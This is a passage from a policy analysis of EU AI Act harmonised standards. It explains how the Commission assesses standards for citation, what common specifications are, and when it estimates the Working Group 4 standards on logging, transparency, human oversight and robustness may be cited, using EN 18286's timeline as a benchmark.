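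The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as support for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. Under the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The JRC brief explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. For example, if a recruitment tool wrongly rejects applicants with foreign diplomas and they never find out why, they are harmed even though the employer may face little risk to its own objectives.

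Better drafting of individual clauses would not fix this kind of mismatch. The JRC brief does say that parts of ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant and that a European standard could refer to them. The 2025 request also lets CEN and CENELEC build on international standards, but only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and approach. The logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, so a reviewer will want to know whom that standard's logs are meant to protect, as well as what they record.

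### Judging legal fit without judging technical content

The Commission says it checks procedure and legal alignment, and is "not empowered to interfere" in technical content if those are in order. This is accurate about who writes the text, since nothing in the Regulation allows officials to replace a committee's test with their own.

It is less convincing as a description of the assessment. The February 2025 reviewers commented on technical content when they criticised the level of detail of technical requirements. Whether a test is "appropriate" under criterion 1.2.17 is an engineering question as well as a legal one. The 2016 guidance also makes the state of the art one of three main criteria for assessing a standard, and no official can apply it without knowing the technology. In the invented example, the Commission would have no grounds to insist on 95% instead of 94%. But it could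 reasonably refuse a pass mark of 60%, using technical judgement to reach the legal conclusion that oversight which fails in two emergencies out of five does not minimise risk.

The guidance allows "appropriate tolerance" because a thorough technical assessment is not always appropriate, and it treats citation as an endorsement based on sufficient, not absolute, certainty. Working Group 4 can therefore expect some deference when it chooses between reasonable methods, but it should not expect any on whether the chosen method protects people well enough.

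### Citation, restriction, refusal and objection

The 2016 guidance, issued about three weeks after the *James Elliott* judgment, divides the decision into three steps. Officials first check formalities, and a failure at this step usually stops the assessment. In the clauses that support legal requirements, the standard may not refer to drafts or to undated editions of other standards. Officials also check whether there were concerns about the inclusiveness of the drafting, so complaints like Corporate Europe Observatory's could in principle be raised again at this step.

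Another formal check applies to series of standards, such as the five-part framework. Officials consider whether there is a meaningful set of parts to cite together, or whether there is any reason not to cite one part alone. The logging standard covers an article of its own, so it should pass fairly easily. The case is less clear for the accuracy and robustness standards, because the request requires them to be coherent with each other and with the cybersecurity standard.

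Next, officials identify which legal requirements the standard claims to support, using Annex ZA. They then assess each claim separately, marking it "yes" if the standard sufficiently satisfies the requirement, "no" if it does not, and "n/a" if it fails to cover the requirement at all. The marks lead to one of three results:

- **Citation.** All the marks are "yes", and the Commission publishes the reference normally.
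- **Citation with restriction.** The Commission publishes the reference with a notice that excludes the presumption of conformity for the requirements listed in it. This is possible if officials can explain the gap briefly and clearly.
- **Refusal.** A single "no" should normally lead to this result. The Commission will reassess the standard only after CEN and CENELEC have amended it.

If the oversight standard dealt well with everything in Article 14 except automation bias, the Commission could cite it with a notice excluding that point. Providers would then have to prove by other means that they had addressed automation bias. If the standard's wording were vague throughout, a short notice could not describe the defect, and the Commission would be more likely to refuse citation. Under the guidance, officials should not cite a standard with an obvious and critical defect while informally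 asking for a correction, since the correction may never come.

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard under Article 11 of the Regulation before or after it is cited. If the objection comes before citation, the Commission consults a committee, whose opinion is not binding, and then decides whether to publish the reference, with or without restriction. If the objection comes after citation, a qualified majority of member states can block the Commission's proposed decision.

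An objector has to explain in detail why the standard "does not entirely satisfy" the legal requirements. The 2016 guidance accepts "sufficient" satisfaction, which is a less strict test, so a standard could pass under the guidance and still be open to challenge. The 2025 request encourages public authorities to take part in the drafting partly to avoid such objections.

### Common specifications

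If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, it must first have requested a standard, and one of the following must be true:

- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns; or
- they do not comply with the request.

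The Commission must also not have cited a standard that covers the relevant requirements, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, so one of the listed conditions already applies to all five Working Group 4 standards. The citation of EN 18286 does not prevent the Commission from adopting common specifications, because that standard supports Article 17, which is outside the section of the Act that contains the requirements for high-risk systems. It is unclear what counts as a "reasonable period", because Article 41 gives no number of months. Common specifications would be hard to justify if a standard were close to its final vote, and much easier to justify if it had just failed its assessment.

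Before adopting common specifications, the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum and obtain the approval of the member states through a committee. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they put more pressure on providers, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications. A company that had built its system around them might then have to adapt it to the standard.

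The Commission told the Ombudsman that it preferred guidance to common specifications. Such guidance could help a provider understand Article 14, but it would give no presumption of conformity. The Commission replied before EN 18286 was cited, and that citation has probably made it less inclined to change its position.

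## Estimating when a Working Group 4 standard will be cited

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only AI Act standard that has gone from enquiry to citation, so its dates are the only direct evidence of how long the process takes.

### How EN 18286 recovered from a failed vote

| Date | Event | Days since the enquiry opened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Enquiry opens | 0 |
| 22 January 2026 | Enquiry closes | 84 |
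| 2 to 6 March 2026 | Experts meet in London to settle disputed comments | 123 to 127 |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal Vote closes | 224 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 255 |
| By 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish it | 273 at most |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it | 349 |

The enquiry lasted twelve weeks, according to Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC reported that the draft failed both voting criteria, because too few national members voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The members also sent 1,288 comments.

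A failed enquiry does not end a project. The editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the London meeting dealt with the answers that experts wanted to reopen. The revised text then went to a Formal Vote. CEN's catalogue record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the vote's closing date. The text passed, but CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gives no voting figures, so it is unclear how many original opponents changed their minds.

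That announcement dates the approval to June, but Digital Policy Alert and the standard itself give 12 July. The June date is probably the end of the vote, and the July date the formal ratification that follows it. The calculations below use 12 July, which gives 94 days to citation. Counting from the end of the vote gives 125 days.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July, six months earlier than a CEN catalogue entry had forecast during the enquiry. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission made its own announcement on 19 October, five days after the citation.

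A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 should read Annex ZA of the published edition together with Implementing Decision 2026/2274, because any restriction would appear in the decision, not the standard.

### Where the five drafts stand in December 2026

None of the Working Group 4 standards is finished. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, names EN 18286 as the only published harmonised standard and describes the rest as under development.

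At the beginning of the year the group still had two drafts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. It settled the last objections to the first on 7 and 9 January and then sent the text to the Commission. It settled the last objections to the second on 28 and 30 January and planned to submit that text in about February. Neither draft went to enquiry in that form. By 11 March, the Serbian standards institute had listed a Part 3 called "Transparency and human oversight", which suggests that the group separated logging first and split transparency from human oversight later.

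The enquiry on the logging standard, prEN 18229-1, opened on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards. The British draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the same date. The project schedule put this step on 12 February 2025, so the draft was more than fifteen months late. If the enquiry lasted twelve weeks, it closed on 20 August. No vote result or comment count appears to be public. The June record lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date.

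DIN lists a German draft edition of the transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, for January 2027. DIN dated its human oversight draft September but released it in early August, so the transparency draft may come out in December, and the European enquiry may open at about the same time. This is an inference from a catalogue entry that still has the part's old title.

**Human oversight (prEN 18229-3).** DIN published the German draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The European enquiry probably opened around the time of publication, in which case it has closed by now.

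**Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5).** DIN's entries for accuracy and robustness list no draft and no date for one.

So far, most of the delay to these standards has come before the enquiry. The logging standard took 139 days to go from the group's last discussion to the public draft. The group discussed the clauses on accuracy and robustness on 30 January, and ten months later there is still no public draft of them. The Commission's comments on the drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from its assessment rather than the group's decision to split the framework.

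### The deadlines, and what happens when they pass

CEN and CENELEC have already missed two delivery dates: April 2025, under the first request, and 31 August 2025, under its replacement.

The current request expires on 28 February 2027. Expiry should not affect EN 18286, because a citation stands until the Commission withdraws or replaces it. It is a problem for standards still in draft, because a harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, and one that CEN and CENELEC adopt in the summer of 2027 would have no current request behind it. The Commission will therefore probably have to extend the request or issue another, as it did in 2025 after the first missed deadline. A new request would probably still cause a committee some disruption if it changed what a standard has to cover.

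The most important dates for providers are when their own duties begin. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products that Annex I covers, such as machinery and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

The duties apply on those dates even if the Commission has not cited any Working Group 4 standards, so older advice that the rules wait for the standards is wrong. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, must meet Article 12 from 2 December 2027, with or without a cited logging standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained that the Commission had proposed in 2025 to make companies comply with the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. Parliament and Council instead took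 the delay in preparing standards, which the Regulation's recitals mention, into account by postponing the rules to fixed dates.

### Working out the dates

EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of the enquiry to citation, and 94 of those days came after adoption. At the same pace, a standard that is to be cited by 2 December 2027 needs:

- an enquiry that opens by 18 December 2026; and
- adoption by 30 August 2027.

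For the later deadline of 2 August 2028, the corresponding dates are 19 August 2027 and 30 April 2028.

The next table applies this pace to each draft. Only the opening date for logging is firm. The date for accuracy and robustness is an assumption, to show what would follow from an enquiry in early spring.

| Standard | Enquiry opens | Adoption | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 28 May 2026 | 7 February 2027 | 12 May 2027 |
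| Human oversight | About 7 August 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 22 July 2027 |
| Transparency | December 2026, if DIN's date holds | Mid-August to mid-September 2027 | Mid-November to mid-December 2027 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 1 March 2027 (assumed) | 11 November 2027 | 13 February 2028 |

On these figures, logging would be cited almost seven months before the Annex III duties begin, and human oversight more than four months before. Transparency could miss that date. If its enquiry opens on 1 December, it would be cited on 15 November 2027, but if the enquiry opens on 31 December, citation would come on 15 December, two weeks too late. Accuracy and robustness would miss the first deadline but could comfortably meet the second.

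The official forecast for logging is later. If CEN and CENELEC do not adopt the standard until the forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, adding 94 days puts citation on 1 September. That would still be in time for December, but three months after the request expires. Even under the faster estimate, they would adopt the standard only three weeks before expiry. The other four standards will almost certainly need an extended or new request.

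### What could make citation earlier

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures for the delayed AI standards. A small drafting group would finish the texts before they went back to the full working groups, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard directly after a positive enquiry, without a Formal Vote.

The drafting group can save time only before the enquiry, and there is little sign that it has. The logging draft went out seven months after the decision, and drafts on two of the other subjects have not yet gone out. Progress might have been even slower without the group.

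Skipping the Formal Vote could save more time. EN 18286 gives no direct measure of the saving, because its enquiry failed and it could not skip the vote, but its dates give a rough upper limit of 97 days. That is the time from the end of the London meeting to the close of the Formal Vote, and it includes editing and assessment as well as the ballot. A standard that saved all 97 days could open its enquiry as late as 25 March 2027 and still be cited by 2 December. Skipping the vote is the most plausible way for the accuracy and robustness standards to be ready in time for Annex III. They would need drafts within the next few months, a positive vote at enquiry, and comments that the group can resolve without technical changes. Resolving comments without technical changes is unlikely if a first enquiry produces more than a thousand of them, as the one for EN 18286 did.

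CEN and CENELEC are also changing their ordinary procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar 2 'The EN Development Process'* (2026) introduced a first batch of changes, including shorter voting phases. A ballot a few weeks shorter would especially help the transparency standard, if the new rules apply to projects already under way.

### What could make it later

The 349 days already include one failed vote, so a Working Group 4 draft that fails its enquiry is not necessarily behind the estimate. A failed Formal Vote would be worse. EN 18286 took 140 days to get from the close of its failed enquiry to the close of the next ballot. If recovering from a second failed vote took as long, the estimated date for the logging standard would move from 12 May to 29 September 2027, and the date for the human oversight standard from 22 July to 9 December, a week after the duties begin.

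A negative assessment before the Formal Vote would also delay citation by about twelve weeks, assuming seven weeks of corrections and a 35-day confirmatory assessment. The human oversight standard would then be cited in mid-October 2027 and the transparency standard in February or March 2028. The delay could be longer, because the 35-day limit is part of the consultants' procedure, which the AI Office might not follow.

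The most damaging outcome is for the Commission to refuse to cite a standard after it has been published. CEN and CENELEC would have to amend the standard before it could be cited, and an amendment with its own enquiry would take almost another year at the pace of EN 18286. If the Commission refused to cite the logging standard in May 2027, providers could lack a presumption of conformity for Article 12 until about April 2028.

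The calculation leaves out a further risk for the logging standard, which is that it depends on other standards. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 had no normative references, so it could move forward alone. The logging draft refers normatively to EN 18286, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18228, the standard on risk management. EN 18286 is now finished, and ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage by June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). prEN 18228 is the most likely to cause a delay. In late 2025, CEN-CENELEC expected its enquiry to begin "soon" (*The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*), but in February 2026 the committee was still waiting for approval of a revised scope, and in October the standard was still under development. Since the Commission does not accept references to drafts in the clauses that matter for citation, the logging standard may have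 to wait for prEN 18228 unless the working group removes or replaces the reference.

### How much weight one case can bear

EN 18286 may have been cited faster than later standards will be, because it was the first of its kind and CEN, CENELEC and the Commission all had a strong interest in showing that the system could deliver one. No other finished AI Act standard was awaiting citation at the time, although the Commission had also received drafts on risk management and on logging, transparency and human oversight. In 2027 its reviewers may receive several finished standards at once, because other working groups are writing standards on risk management, bias, datasets and cybersecurity. The drafts on bias and datasets were due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, so they could reach the final assessment at about the same time as those on human oversight and transparency. If the extra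 workload doubled the 94 days between adoption and citation, the estimated citation dates would move to late October 2027 for human oversight and early 2028 for transparency.

Working Group 4 also has less established practice to draw on. EN 18286 is a quality management standard, which describes how a company organises its work, and it could build on ISO 9001, which companies have used for decades. Working Group 4 has to specify tests for human oversight and robustness, where practice is much less established, and this could mean more comments and a harder assessment. But each part of the framework is narrower than EN 18286, and the group now has an example of what the Commission accepts.

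The estimates are therefore more useful for ranking the standards than for predicting citation dates. A company that sells Annex III systems can reasonably plan for a cited logging standard before December 2027 and, with less confidence, for one on human oversight. It should prepare its own evidence for accuracy and robustness now. For transparency, it should watch when the enquiry opens, because any delay past 18 December 2026 leaves less time for the later steps.
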